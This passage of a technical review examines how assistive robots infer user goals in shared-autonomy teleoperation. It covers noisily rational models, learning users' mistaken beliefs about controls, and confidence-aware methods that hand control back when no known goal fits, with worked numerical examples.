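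One way to avoid a fixed compromise is to adjust the robot's share of control to how well the user is doing. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* describes systems that take more control when the user is slow or gives erratic commands. This could make matters worse if the user model is wrong, because someone fighting a robot that is heading for the wrong goal will also be slow and seem erratic, and the rule would give that robot more control.

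### A matched user in a 2026 experiment

Researchers still test new systems on users who behave as the robot assumes. Paterson, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm*, simulated an arm that had to touch two out of four objects at once. The robot showed previews of possible movements, chosen to be as informative as possible, and the user, rather than steering, indicated whether each one was satisfactory. The user was more likely to approve better previews, and a number like β set how sharply the answers depended on quality.

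The simulated user drew its answers from the same family of models that the robot used to interpret them, and the true pair of objects was always among the six pairs the robot considered. Under these conditions the arm completed the task in 73.4% of 576 episodes, compared with 97.9% when the robot knew the targets from the start. The robot's leading guess at the end was the correct pair in 17% to 47% of episodes, depending on the number of links in the arm, while a random guess would be correct 17% of the time.

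Paterson and colleagues say they deliberately matched the user to the model as a controlled first test, and that the results do not establish that the method is robust when real people differ from the model. The experiment therefore measures how well the robot infers what a user wants when its assumptions about that user are correct.

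## Modelling the user's errors and mistaken beliefs

Lowering β, capping the robot's belief and giving the user more control limit the damage from a wrong user model but leave the model wrong. Other researchers want to correct the model instead. They argue that a user's steering may look poor but be nearly optimal given what the user believes, so a robot that learned those beliefs could interpret the steering correctly.

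*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) applies this idea to mistaken beliefs about how a machine moves. It treats a bad input as a good input for the machine the user imagines, whereas the noisily rational model treats it as a random departure from a good one. The paper cites a classic finding in cognitive science that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects fly. A user with such a belief errs in the same direction every time, which the noisily rational model cannot describe with any value of β.

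### Learning the user's internal dynamics model

The user's internal dynamics model, T(x′ | x, u), is the probability the user gives to each next state x′ if they make input u in state x. Engineers normally learn how a machine moves by recording states, inputs and the resulting states. That does not work for a mistaken belief, because the states the user expected often did not occur. The robot observes only the inputs and has to find expectations under which those inputs would make sense.

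The soft Bellman equation connects the two. Let r(x, u, x′) be the user's reward for one step, and let Q(x, u) be the total reward the user expects from making input u now and continuing to steer in the same noisily rational way afterwards. Then

Q(x, u) = Σ T(x′ | x, u) · [r(x, u, x′) + γ · V(x′)]

V(x) = ln Σ exp(Q(x, u))

The first sum runs over next states and the second over inputs. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. V(x) is the value of being in state x. It is a smoothed version of the largest Q in that state, which is why the equation is called soft. The probability that the user makes input u is

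P(u | x) = exp(Q(x, u) − V(x))

This is the noisily rational model with Q as the score and β absorbed into the size of the rewards, except that Q depends on the effects the user expects rather than the real ones.

Neither Q nor T is known at the start, so Reddy and colleagues have the user perform training tasks whose rewards the robot knows, such as steering to a marked spot. Each task has its own Q-function, because the reward differs from task to task. All the tasks share one T, because the same person is steering. The method then looks for the Q-functions and the T that minimize

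cost = −Σ ln P(u | x) + (ρ/2) · Σ δ(x, u)²

The first term is small when the Q-functions make the user's recorded inputs probable. In the second, δ is the Bellman error, the left side of the soft Bellman equation minus the right side, and ρ sets how heavily the method penalizes it. The penalty forces the Q-functions to be roughly those of a person who holds the beliefs T and wants the known reward. Without it, the fit could pick Q-functions that make every recorded input look ideal, which would reveal nothing about T. When the states are continuous, the method cannot check the equation everywhere, so it checks a random sample of states and inputs and assumes the user expects a single outcome from each input.

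A single training task is not enough to infer what the user believes their inputs do. If the user always steers to the same target, every input looks optimal under the assumption that they believe any input leads straight there. That inferred belief is useless for any other task. Training on several tasks rules it out, because the same set of beliefs must then explain steering towards different targets.

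Reddy and colleagues also tried a restriction they call the action intent prior. It assumes that the user always expects something that the real machine could do, just not in response to the input they made:

T(x′ | x, u) = Σ T_real(x′ | x, u_int) · f(u_int | x, u)

Here u_int is the input the user would have made if they had understood the machine, and the sum runs over all such inputs. The method then learns f, the probability of each intended input given the actual one. This keeps the learned beliefs close to reality, which helps if the user is mistaken about what each input does but may not help if they expect something physically impossible.

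Once the robot has learned T, it can assist without a goal set. When the user makes an input u_h, the robot executes the input u that minimizes

D(T(x′ | x, u_h) ‖ T_real(x′ | x, u))

The robot executes the input whose actual outcome best matches the outcome the user expected, with the match again measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

### Correcting the misjudged stick

One number describes the mistaken belief of the user who misjudges the stick by 60 degrees: the angle between where the user expects the arm to go and where it goes. If the robot asks this user to steer to A, each push moves the arm at 30 degrees. With β = 1, the log-likelihood of each push is 0.5 higher under an offset of 60 degrees than under an offset of zero, so ten pushes are 148 times as likely under the 60-degree offset.

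The ten pushes fit another belief equally well. The user might think the stick is mirrored, so that a push that actually moves the arm at 30 degrees should move it at 90. The robot can tell the two beliefs apart when the user steers to B, because a user with the rotated belief moves the arm at −60 degrees and one with the mirrored belief moves it at 120. If the robot had trained only on A and settled on the mirrored belief, it would respond to the first push for B from a user with the rotated belief by moving the arm at 180 degrees, directly away from B.

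With the right offset, the robot scores a push by where the user expected the arm to go. Every push for A then adds 1 to the log-odds of A, where it previously subtracted 0.37, and after five pushes A has a probability of 99.3%. Any learned offset within 45 degrees of the true one still leads the robot to the right goal, whether the user wants A or B. The transfer rule, by contrast, passes any remaining error straight to the arm. If the robot has learned an offset of 50 degrees, the arm moves at 80 degrees when the user wants 90.

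The two uses of the learned belief also differ when the user's goal is missing from the list. A user who wants to go to 170 degrees gets there with the transfer rule, which does not use a list. If the robot instead uses the corrected pushes to choose between A and B, it still becomes sure of A, because correcting the user model does not add a goal to the list.

### Simulated users and joint estimation

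Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users whose beliefs they could set. In a grid of 49 squares, they scrambled a user's controls, so that "left" might move the user down. The method inferred the users' beliefs accurately, especially when the scrambling was the same in every square, and its accuracy improved with more training tasks. The action intent prior helped in some cases with uniform scrambling but had mixed effects when the scrambling varied from square to square.

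In another simulation, the arrow keys controlled the acceleration of a moving point, but the user steered as though the keys set its velocity and the point had no inertia. Without help, this user swung back and forth around the target or left the area. The method recovered both mistakes, and with the transfer rule the user tended to go straight to the target. These users fitted the method's assumptions, like the simulated user in the experiment by Paterson and colleagues, because they steered almost optimally given their mistaken beliefs. They also supplied 1,000 demonstrations for each training task, far more than a person could be expected to provide.

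The remaining simulation is the closest to goal inference. The robot had to infer an unknown reward from the steering of a user with scrambled controls. It learned the wrong reward when it assumed that the user understood the controls, but it could recover the right one if it first learned the user's beliefs about them on tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues also tested a variant of an existing algorithm, Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics, which learns the reward and the beliefs at the same time. The variant did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

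The misjudged stick shows why it is hard to estimate the user's goal and error together. Pushes that move the arm at 30 degrees could come from someone who wants A and is off by 60 degrees one way, or from someone who wants B and is off by 30 degrees the other way. Both explanations fit perfectly unless the robot already knows something about the goal or the error. Reddy and colleagues cite a general impossibility result that covers this case. Their method can in principle run without known rewards, but they found that this usually makes the correct beliefs too hard to learn. The method therefore depends on a calibration session in which the robot knows what the user wants.

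### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play the video game Lunar Lander to find out whether real people hold beliefs that the method can learn. The player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, each of which served as a training task. After 9 to 18 practice games, each participant played 45 games with assistance and 45 without.

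Seven numbers, including engine power and game speed, determine the physics of the game. The method tested 100 random settings of these numbers to find those under which participants' play would have been closest to optimal. Game speed mattered far more than the other six, and the best-fitting speed was slower than the real one. Participants played as though the lander would move more slowly and experience weaker forces than it did, and they often crashed.

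Reddy and colleagues found that participants landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with assistance. In an analysis of variance, both effects were very large relative to the remaining variation (F = 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, with p below 0.0001 for each). Participants also switched between thrusters much more often with assistance, making 84 actions per minute compared with 18 without it.

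With assistance, players' agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not significant. One would expect this pattern if the assistance changed what the inputs did to match what players meant by them. Agreement with "I didn't crash" rose from 1.17 to 3.00, still below the midpoint, so even assisted players seem to have crashed often.

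The lander's slower movement might explain the gain. The learned belief was mainly that the game runs slowly, so matching it meant making the lander respond more slowly, and its average speed fell by 30%. A slower lander is easier to land for anyone with ordinary reflexes, whatever they believe about its physics. The jump in actions per minute also fits this explanation, since players had more time to respond to each change in the lander's motion. Practice does not explain the gain, because the order of the two conditions varied between participants so that learning would not favor either one.

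The study had no condition in which the game simply ran slower, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Reddy and colleagues raise a related possibility, that people know the real dynamics but cannot plan with them fast enough and so fall back on a simpler model. This would produce the same inputs as a mistaken belief.

The study by Reddy and colleagues did not test whether the method can learn one person's particular error. They assisted each participant with a model trained on all the earlier participants' unassisted games. They then trained a separate model on each participant's own games and confirmed that it was the same as the shared one. The participants all seem to have needed the same correction, which a designer could have made once by adjusting the game.

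For assistive arms, the study therefore supports only the conclusion that people's errors in an unfamiliar control task can have a consistent structure, and that compensating for it can help a great deal. It provides little evidence about a user who misjudges the direction of a stick, because such a user would not benefit much from a slower arm. The learned models were also small, with at most seven parameters in the continuous tasks. Reddy and colleagues say that larger models would need better ways of ruling out beliefs that fit the data by chance.

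### Evidence from brain-machine interfaces

Stronger evidence that mistaken internal models cause errors comes from animals. In a brain-machine interface, a computer turns recorded brain activity into the movements of a cursor. The experimenter chooses the mapping from brain activity to movement and so knows it exactly. Golub, Chase and Yu (2013) found in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration* that their subject's internal model differed from the real mapping and explained the recorded neural signals significantly better than the real mapping did.

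Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, extended this work with two rhesus monkeys that were already good at the task. The monkeys hit nearly every target, usually in less than a second, but sometimes took roundabout paths. Their vision lagged behind the cursor by 100 milliseconds in one monkey and 133 in the other, yet their commands pointed to the target from the cursor's current position rather than from where they had last seen it. They must therefore have been using an internal model to predict the cursor's position.

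Golub and colleagues assumed that the monkey always aims straight at the target from where it predicts the cursor to be, and looked for the internal model most consistent with the neural activity. Under that model, the monkey's commands pointed much closer to the target than the cursor actually went. The mismatch between the internal model and the real mapping accounted for about 65% of the cursor's errors (70% in one monkey and 59% in the other). On many of the roundabout paths, the neural activity was right for the mapping the monkey seemed to assume. To rule out random neural variation as the cause, they simulated monkeys that understood the mapping perfectly but had equally noisy neurons. The models extracted from these simulations explained the errors worse than the real mapping did.

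When Golub and colleagues fitted the internal model to the cursor's movements alone, without the activity of the individual neurons, it no longer explained the monkeys' errors. This should worry designers of assistive robots, because a robot that receives only joystick inputs has similarly little information. The comparison is inexact, however, because the monkeys' mistakes concerned how tens of neurons combine to produce a two-component velocity, and most of that information is lost in the cursor's movement. A person's mistake about a joystick concerns the two axes that the robot can observe.

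### Slips and misperceptions

A user who understands the robot can still send it the wrong command by mistake. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) address slips in operating the interface in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*. Their system infers which physical action the user intended, which may differ from the one the interface measured, and corrects the command. In a study with ten people, this assistance significantly reduced task completion time, the number of mode switches, mental workload and frustration.

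The action intent prior has the same form, a probability for the intended input given the actual one, but the errors have a different cause. The robot should also expect different inputs next, because a misunderstanding affects every input until the user corrects it, while a slip affects only some.

The user may also be wrong about the state of the world, for instance because the video feed is delayed or the camera distorts distances. *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) changes what the user sees and leaves their commands alone. Its assistant estimates the true state, predicts what the user would conclude from each picture or message it could show, and shows the one that brings the user's conclusion closest to its own estimate. It uses past tasks with known goals to learn how the user interprets what they see, much as the 2018 method learns internal dynamics. It can then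 assist with a new task without being given or inferring the goal, because a user with an accurate picture of the situation can choose their own actions.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on 12 people in four tasks. The results are fairly clear for the two tasks in which the researchers knew the user's problem in advance. In one, participants drove a simulated car using a video feed that kept freezing for a quarter of a second. They did significantly better when the assistant filled the gaps with predicted images, and the order of conditions varied between participants. In the other, participants had to identify a handwritten digit that appeared one row of pixels at a time. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.2% when the assistant chose informative rows, a significant but small gain.

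The other two tasks required the assistant to learn the user's bias. In one, people navigated a grid using messages about nearby objects, some of which were missing from their map. The assistant learned not to mention the missing objects, and people then reached their goals significantly faster. In the other, a version of Lunar Lander, players only had to keep the craft level. The assistant learned that players underestimated the tilt, so it exaggerated the tilt indicator by a different amount for each player, and the craft stayed significantly more level. In both tasks, however, people always played with the learned assistance last, because the assistant needed their earlier games as training data, so practice may also have helped. Reddy and colleagues argue that practice was not the main reason, because performance improved abruptly when the assistance began.

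In the two studies, Reddy and colleagues attributed poor play in much the same game to different errors. In 2018 they modelled players as mistaken about how fast the lander moves, and in 2020 as mistaken about how far it leans, and correcting for the error helped both times. The two versions had different goals, and players may well make both mistakes, but a correction's success is weak evidence that the user holds the mistaken belief it assumes.

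For the user in the running example, the robot could correct the error by rotating either the commands or the camera picture, and the two corrections could be interchangeable. Someone who watches the arm through a camera turned by 60 degrees, without realizing it, could make exactly the same pushes as someone who misjudges the stick.

### Errors that persist from one input to the next

All these methods require a designer to decide in advance what kind of mistake to look for. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assume only that a person's errors are consistent. Their example is someone who takes the longer route to work four days in a row. A robot that knows the person wants to get to the office and uses the noisily rational model will still predict the shorter route on the fifth day, because in that model earlier choices carry no information about later ones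 once the goal and current state are fixed.

The alternative is to apply the exponential rule to whole policies. A policy specifies how a person acts in every state, so each one amounts to a set of habits. The probability of a policy π is

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that someone following π would collect on average, with later rewards discounted. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, as before. But each action now tells the robot which policy the person is following, and so what they will do when they come back to the same state or a similar one.

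There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network. The network takes the current state and a set of random numbers, and each set produces a different policy. It is trained to produce policies that perform well and differ from one another. A second network learns from thousands of simulated runs to predict a person's next action from their earlier ones. If the reward is known, neither network requires recordings of people.

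Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, the noisily rational model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. After observing a person for less than three minutes, the new model did almost as well as one trained directly on recordings of other players.

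Laidlaw and Dragan also tested the new model as a basis for helping. An artificial partner trained with it cooperated better than one trained with the noisily rational model, though the "human" player was a simulation trained on recordings. The reason for the improvement is less clear than the prediction results suggest, because partners that could remember the player's earlier actions did about as well as partners that could not. Adapting to the individual therefore does not seem to have caused the improvement. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may be harder to train.

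The reward was known in all of these experiments, whereas in assistive teleoperation the robot has to infer the goal. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve the inference of rewards too, but leave that to future work. A simplified version of the idea shows how it could help with the user who habitually swings to the right before heading for A. Suppose the robot's model assigns a 10% chance that a user who wants A has this habit, and assumes that during the swing such a user pushes just like someone who wants B. The odds in favor of B can then never exceed 10 to 1, however long the swing lasts. After five pushes to the right, B has a probability of 90%, compared with 99.3% when the model leaves out the habit, and after fifty it has 91%. Once the user turns towards A, three straight pushes make A the more likely goal.

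This roughly matches the result of a belief limit of 0.95, but here the limit comes from an explicit assumption about people and applies only to behaviour that the habit could explain. Users who do want B are worse off. As long as they could still be swinging round to A, the robot cannot be more than 91% sure that they want B, so a robot that waits until it is 95% sure would not help them.

### When people choose to correct the robot

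The noisily rational model also omits what users reveal by when they decide to step in while the robot is moving. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, examined recordings of 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put blocks into matching holes. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong place, and people could take hold of it and move it at any time. They did so 3,585 times.

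Wang and colleagues trained a model on seven features of the arm's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the goal and how smoothly it moved, to predict when the user would correct it. The model predicted corrections better than one based on the noisily rational account of why people intervene, which used only the efficiency of the path. Its better predictions depended on the history of the motion as well as its current state.

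The study also tested whether the timing of a correction helps the robot infer the goal. For every possible goal location, the robot can work out how likely a person with that goal would have been to step in at that moment. At the start of a correction, when the robot knows only where the person took hold and which way they began to push, adding the timing gave significantly better estimates of the goal. This advantage disappeared when the data included corrections from the last tenth of the motion, where timing made the estimates worse. Timing also did not help once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very near the goal.

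Wang and colleagues analysed these physical corrections to an arm that moved by itself only afterwards, so no robot in their experiments has yet used this information to assist anyone. In shared autonomy, the comparable moment is when a user begins to push against the robot's help. Recording that moment may be worthwhile when the arm has started towards the wrong goal, since a correction is most useful to the robot in the first fraction of a second after it begins.

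### Differences between users and changes with practice

A model of one person's errors may not fit the next person. In *Adaptor*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) try to avoid fitting each user separately. Their system builds on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The user demonstrates part of a task with handheld controllers, and the system infers the user's goal and completes the rest. To prepare the system for different users, the researchers add random noise to expert demonstrations during training. They also reduce each demonstration to the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, reproduce the path to within a chosen error.

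Eleven people used Adaptor for six tasks, including folding a shirt and stacking cubes. Average success per task ranged from 67% to 91%, compared with 33% to 64% for direct teleoperation. Liu, Yin and colleagues randomly assigned participants to 30, 60 or 120 minutes of practice. With direct teleoperation, success was 38% after 30 minutes of practice and 83% after 120 minutes. With Adaptor, it was 83% and 95%.

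They present this narrower range as evidence that the system generalizes across users. However, the standard deviations they report, 22 points for direct teleoperation and 6 for Adaptor, measure the spread between the averages for the three practice times, not between people. The robot also does much of the work alone, so a user's skill would matter less even if the system had learned nothing about how users differ. In two simulated tasks, though, moderate training noise produced higher success than none, which suggests that the noise itself helps.

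The added noise is independent at each moment, like the errors in the noisily rational model, so it prepares Adaptor for shaky users but not for a user whose every movement is off by the same 60 degrees. Liu, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that Adaptor still misjudges users who behave very differently from the demonstrator, such as untrained novices. Adaptor did better on nine of ten survey measures. The exception was perceived safety, because users could not intervene once the robot took over.

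Their figures for direct teleoperation also matter for the method of learning internal dynamics, because Reddy and colleagues assume that the user's beliefs stay the same. They consider this reasonable for someone who has had some practice but still finds the system hard to control. If success can more than double between 30 minutes and two hours of practice, the user's errors that a robot learned in the first session may be gone by the second. Research on movement treats such changes as a normal part of learning. Pierella, Casadio and colleagues (2019), for example, titled their paper *The dynamics of motor learning through the formation of internal models*, and Golub and colleagues altered the mapping in their brain-machine interface to study how the monkeys' internal models adapted.

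An outdated correction can be worse than none. Suppose the robot has learned to turn every push by 60 degrees, and the user gradually learns the stick. Once the user's error falls below 30 degrees, the correction adds more error than it removes. When the user has fully learned the stick and pushes straight at B, the robot treats the push as meant for 60 degrees. Each push then adds 0.37 to the log-odds of A, which is the same error as at the start with A and B swapped.

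The assistance may also slow the user's learning. With the transfer rule, the arm does what the user expected, so the user never sees the mistakes that would show them how it really moves. This is not a problem while the correction is in place, but the user will be unprepared for a robot without it.

The robot could refit its model as the user changes, provided it keeps finding out what the user wanted. The assistant in *Assisted Perception* asks after each task what the user was trying to do, then retrains on all the tasks so far. Reddy and colleagues assume that people do not change how they interpret what they see once the assistance begins, but report that when people do adapt, it tends to improve their performance. But because the assistant keeps the old data, a user's early mistakes would still influence its corrections after the user had stopped making them.

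## Measuring whether any known goal explains the user

Designers can correct a user model only for errors they anticipate. A robot arm that assists one person for years will encounter other errors, as well as goals that nobody listed. Some researchers therefore accept that the user model will sometimes be wrong, and have the robot check how well the model fits the user's steering. When no known goal explains the steering, the robot helps less or hands back control.

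*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) argues that a robot needs to estimate whether any of its hypotheses is right, because its belief over them cannot reveal that the right one is missing. A designer could give the robot a larger set of hypotheses or keep enlarging it, but even a complex model may leave something out, and a robot that keeps revising its model may overfit to the latest data.

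The user's steering contains evidence about whether any known goal explains it. Five pushes towards the unlisted goal at 170 degrees were slightly less likely under goal A than under random steering, but normalization discarded this information. The robot can keep it by estimating β separately for each goal during the task. A high estimate means the user's inputs are close to the best ones for that goal, while an estimate near zero means the goal explains them no better than random steering would. β then measures the robot's confidence in its explanation, so a low value does not necessarily mean the user is erratic.

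### Confidence in predictions about pedestrians

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses β in this way for a quadcopter flying around a walking person. The quadcopter predicts where the person will go from a list of likely destinations. But people also walk to places that aren't on the list, or step around a spill that is missing from its model, and a quadcopter that relies too heavily on its prediction may get dangerously close to them.

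Their robot assigns a probability to each of about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every step the person takes, just as other robots update the probabilities of goals. Suppose the robot in the running example considers only the values 0.1, 1 and 10, and starts with equal probabilities. After five pushes at 170 degrees, scored for goal A, the probabilities are 60% for 0.1, 40% for 1, and practically zero for 10. If the five pushes instead miss a goal's direction by 30 degrees, the probability is 59% for 10 and only 2% for 0.1. The robot can therefore rule out a high β after a few inputs, but takes longer to distinguish a poor explanation from a mediocre one.

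Between updates, the quadcopter gradually gives less weight to old observations, as Jain and Argall's robot does when inferring goals. This lets its confidence recover when a person stops wandering and heads for a known destination. While confidence is low, the person's predicted positions spread out, so the quadcopter leaves them more room.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and flew a simulated quadcopter through the recordings. They compared a version that estimated β with two that fixed it at 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known destination, all three versions did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill missing from the robot's map, the version that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and was also faster, while both fixed versions came closer to the people. When people headed for an unlisted destination, all three versions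 kept similar distances, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster. The recorded walkers could not react to the quadcopter, so the experiment did not test the feedback between person and robot that complicates teleoperation.

### Demonstrations and physical corrections

Bobu and colleagues extended the idea to robots that learn what a person wants from demonstrations or from pushes on the arm. Their robot represents a person's objective as a set of weights on features of the motion, and keeps a joint belief over the weights and β. They asked 12 people to guide an arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three features: motion efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop.

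When participants tried to keep the coffee away from the laptop, the robot inferred the correct objective with a high β from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, a feature the robot lacked, its belief spread over all the objectives at the lowest values of β. But when participants started in a different position and moved the arm between the same two places, some of the paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop. From those paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the objective was to avoid the laptop.

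The check also raised false alarms. When the objective was to keep the cup close to the table, the optimal path was to lower the cup to the table at once and keep it there, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt at an objective the robot knew, though the robot could identify the objective from all 12 demonstrations together.

For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues estimate β from wasted effort. The robot calculates how the push changes each feature it knows about, then finds the gentlest push that would have made the same change. A person who pushes much harder than this, or mostly sideways, is probably trying to change something the robot doesn't know about. To decide what counts as a low β, the researchers first told 12 other people what to correct, so it was clear which corrections the robot should be able to explain. The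 β estimates were significantly higher for the corrections it should be able to explain (p = 0.0017).

In a user study with another 12 people, the robot learned less from corrections with a low β. When the correction concerned a feature the robot did not know about, its final behaviour was significantly closer to the intended behaviour than with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When the robot knew the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported significantly less unwanted learning, but did not rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

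The robot's response to low confidence depends on the application. The quadcopter keeps its distance. The arm learning from corrections already has its own task, so it largely ignores a push it cannot explain and continues. In teleoperation, the sensible response is almost the opposite, because the unexplained input is the user's only way of getting what they want.

### From excess cost to the user's share

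Zurek and colleagues made this change in their 2021 method, Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy. They assign each goal a cost function C, such as the sum of the arm's distances from the goal along its path, and apply the noisily rational model to whole paths instead of single inputs. The probability of the path so far depends on two totals, one over all paths from the current position to the goal and one over all paths from the start to the goal.

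These totals are too hard to compute for an arm with many joints. Zurek and colleagues approximate them with Laplace's method, which replaces each total with a bell curve around the cheapest path. After t time steps, with k numbers in each action, the log-probability of the path so far is roughly

(t · k / 2) · ln β − β · E + a constant

E = C(path so far) + C(best completion) − C(best path from the start)

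E is the excess cost: how much more the task will cost, even if the user steers perfectly from now on, than if they had done so from the beginning. The first term favours a high β, because a sharper model gives more probability to paths close to the best one. The second favours a low β if the user has strayed. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives t · k / (2β) − E = 0, so the best estimate is

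β̂ = t · k / (2E)

The estimate is thus high when the excess cost per time step is low. Including t in the formula corrects for longer paths giving the user more chances to stray.

If the user's first step is perfect, the excess cost E is zero and the estimate of β would be infinite. Zurek and colleagues avoid this by adding a constant, λ, to E, which amounts to a prior that favours low values of β. Even a user who steers perfectly must then do so for some time before the robot becomes highly confident.

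The robot finds the most likely goal and uses that goal's β̂ to set the user's share of control:

user's share = min(1, 1/β̂)

The user has full control when β̂ is 1 or below, half the control at β̂ = 2, and a tenth at β̂ = 10. Zurek and colleagues also use these estimates to detect missing goals. If β̂ is below a threshold for every known goal, the robot asks the user to demonstrate what they want.

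For comparison, a rule based on the robot's belief would set the robot's share of control to (n · b − 1) / (n − 1), where n is the number of goals and b is the probability of the leading one. This share is 0 when all the goals are equally likely and 1 when the robot is certain. After five pushes towards the unlisted goal at 170 degrees, the rule would give the robot 99% of the control.

### One failure detected, another missed

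In the running example, the robot can fit β exactly by choosing the value that makes the model's average cosine between push and goal equal the observed average. The table applies the rule for the user's share to several users, leaving out λ.

| What the user wants and does | Leading goal | Estimated β | User's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the unlisted goal at 170°, pushes straight at it | A | 0.35 | 1 |
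| Wants an unlisted goal at 120°, pushes straight at it | A | 4.1 | 0.25 |
| Wants A, always pushes 30° to the right of it | A | 4.1 | 0.25 |
| Wants A, with random errors like those the model expects at β = 1 | A | about 1 | about 1 |
| Wants A, misjudges the stick by 60° | B | 4.1 | 0.25 |

(The approximate formula, with one free number per push for its direction, gives 0.6 and 3.7 instead of 0.35 and 4.1, which leads to the same conclusions.)

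The check works for the user who wants the goal at 170 degrees. The robot still assigns A a much higher probability than B, but A explains the pushes so badly that the user keeps full control and can steer to the goal.

The estimate fails for the user who misjudges the stick. Their pushes move the arm at 30 degrees, which is a fairly good path to B, so the robot takes three quarters of the control and turns the arm to about 7 degrees. The estimate measures how well a goal explains the steering under the robot's model of the controls, so if that model is wrong, the wrong goal can explain the steering very well. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that a low β does not show whether the robot is missing a hypothesis or has a wrong model of how people choose their inputs.

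The robot also fails to detect an unlisted goal that is near a listed one. It gives the user heading for 120 degrees the same estimate as a slightly careless user who wants A. In this layout, a user who pushes steadily keeps full control only if their goal is more than 63 degrees from both A and B, which is true of about 40% of directions. With three listed goals spaced evenly around the circle, no direction is more than 60 degrees from a listed goal, so the robot would always take some control. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation, because the more a set of hypotheses can explain, the more likely one of them is to explain any given input. They expect a robot with a rich set of hypotheses to need many varied inputs to discover that none of them fits.

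The rule also gives little help to some users whom the robot models correctly. A user who wants A and steers with exactly the noise assumed in the original model has an estimated β of about 1, and so gets almost no assistance.

A different threshold would change this, and the choice of 1 is arbitrary. The model depends only on β multiplied by cost, so if a designer measures the same cost in metres instead of centimetres, β becomes 100 times as large. The estimate of 0.35 would become 35, and the user with the unlisted goal would keep only 3% of the control. Bobu and colleagues point out that the absolute value of β has no universal meaning. They fix the overall size of the weights so that the robot can compare objectives, and they recommend calibrating the threshold on a few simulated paths.

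The robot's motion may also raise its confidence. If the excess cost is computed from the arm's actual path, as it seems to be with the sum-of-distances cost, it includes the robot's contribution. Once the robot has turned the arm to 7 degrees, the new part of the path fits B with a β of about 60. Javdani and colleagues avoided this feedback loop by counting only the user's inputs. The loop does not start if confidence is low from the beginning, but it could make an early mistake hard to reverse.

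### Tests on a simulated arm

Zurek and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated seven-joint arm under expert keyboard control. The tasks were to reach a known goal, to reach an unknown goal, and to pour from a cup at an unknown location. For the known goal, the robot's confidence rose as the arm approached, and it gradually took more control. In the other two tasks, β was slightly higher for the nearest known goal than for the other known goal, but never high enough to reduce the user's share of control. A standard blending method, which helps more as the arm gets closer to the predicted goal, took over when the path passed near a known goal, and the user then had to work against it.

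In the user study, 11 people did the same three tasks with no assistance, with blending and with the confidence-aware method. Before each task they saw an example of the path they were supposed to follow. The researchers measured how far participants departed from this path and how many keys they pressed.

With the known goal, the confidence-aware method required significantly less effort than no assistance (p < 0.0001) and led to smaller errors (p = 0.0013). It was also no worse than blending, within a small margin. For the unknown tasks, before the robot had learned them, the method did significantly better than blending on effort (p = 0.0005) and error (p = 0.005). It did about as well as no assistance, as one would expect if the robot rarely intervened.

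A third measure, the smoothness of the motion, can be a misleading indicator of good assistance. In the pouring task, the arm moved more smoothly with blending than with the other methods, but Zurek and colleagues report that the robot had forced users to the wrong goal, so they could not pour.

Participants then gave five demonstrations of each unknown task, from which the robot learned new cost functions. In the pouring task, the learned assistance significantly reduced effort (p < 0.0001) and made the motion smoother (p = 0.0054) compared with no assistance. In the simpler reaching task, it reduced effort but did not reduce error or make the motion smoother. Participants rated all the methods poorly on the unknown tasks, including the confidence-aware method before learning, and gave good ratings only after the robot had learned the task.

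The comparison with blending is the more convincing result, because the order of the methods varied between participants. The trials with learned goals always came last, after each participant had demonstrated the task five times, so practice may explain some of the improvement in those trials. Ten of the 11 participants were men, all were between 20 and 30 years old, and most had a technical background. Zurek and colleagues also caution that a keyboard and a simulator do not reproduce the difficulty of steering a real arm with a joystick, and that a very noisy user with a known goal could be mistaken for a user with a new one.

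### Comparing the user with their own past

A robot can also check whether the user's behaviour is familiar without calculating costs. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) builds on the observation that people repeat important tasks every day. Its robot records each session and, without a list of goals, trains a neural network to recognize the task from the user's inputs and imitate what the user did before. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell recorded behaviour from distorted copies of it. The robot takes more control when the user's latest input resembles behaviour from a past session, and returns control to the user when the input looks unfamiliar.

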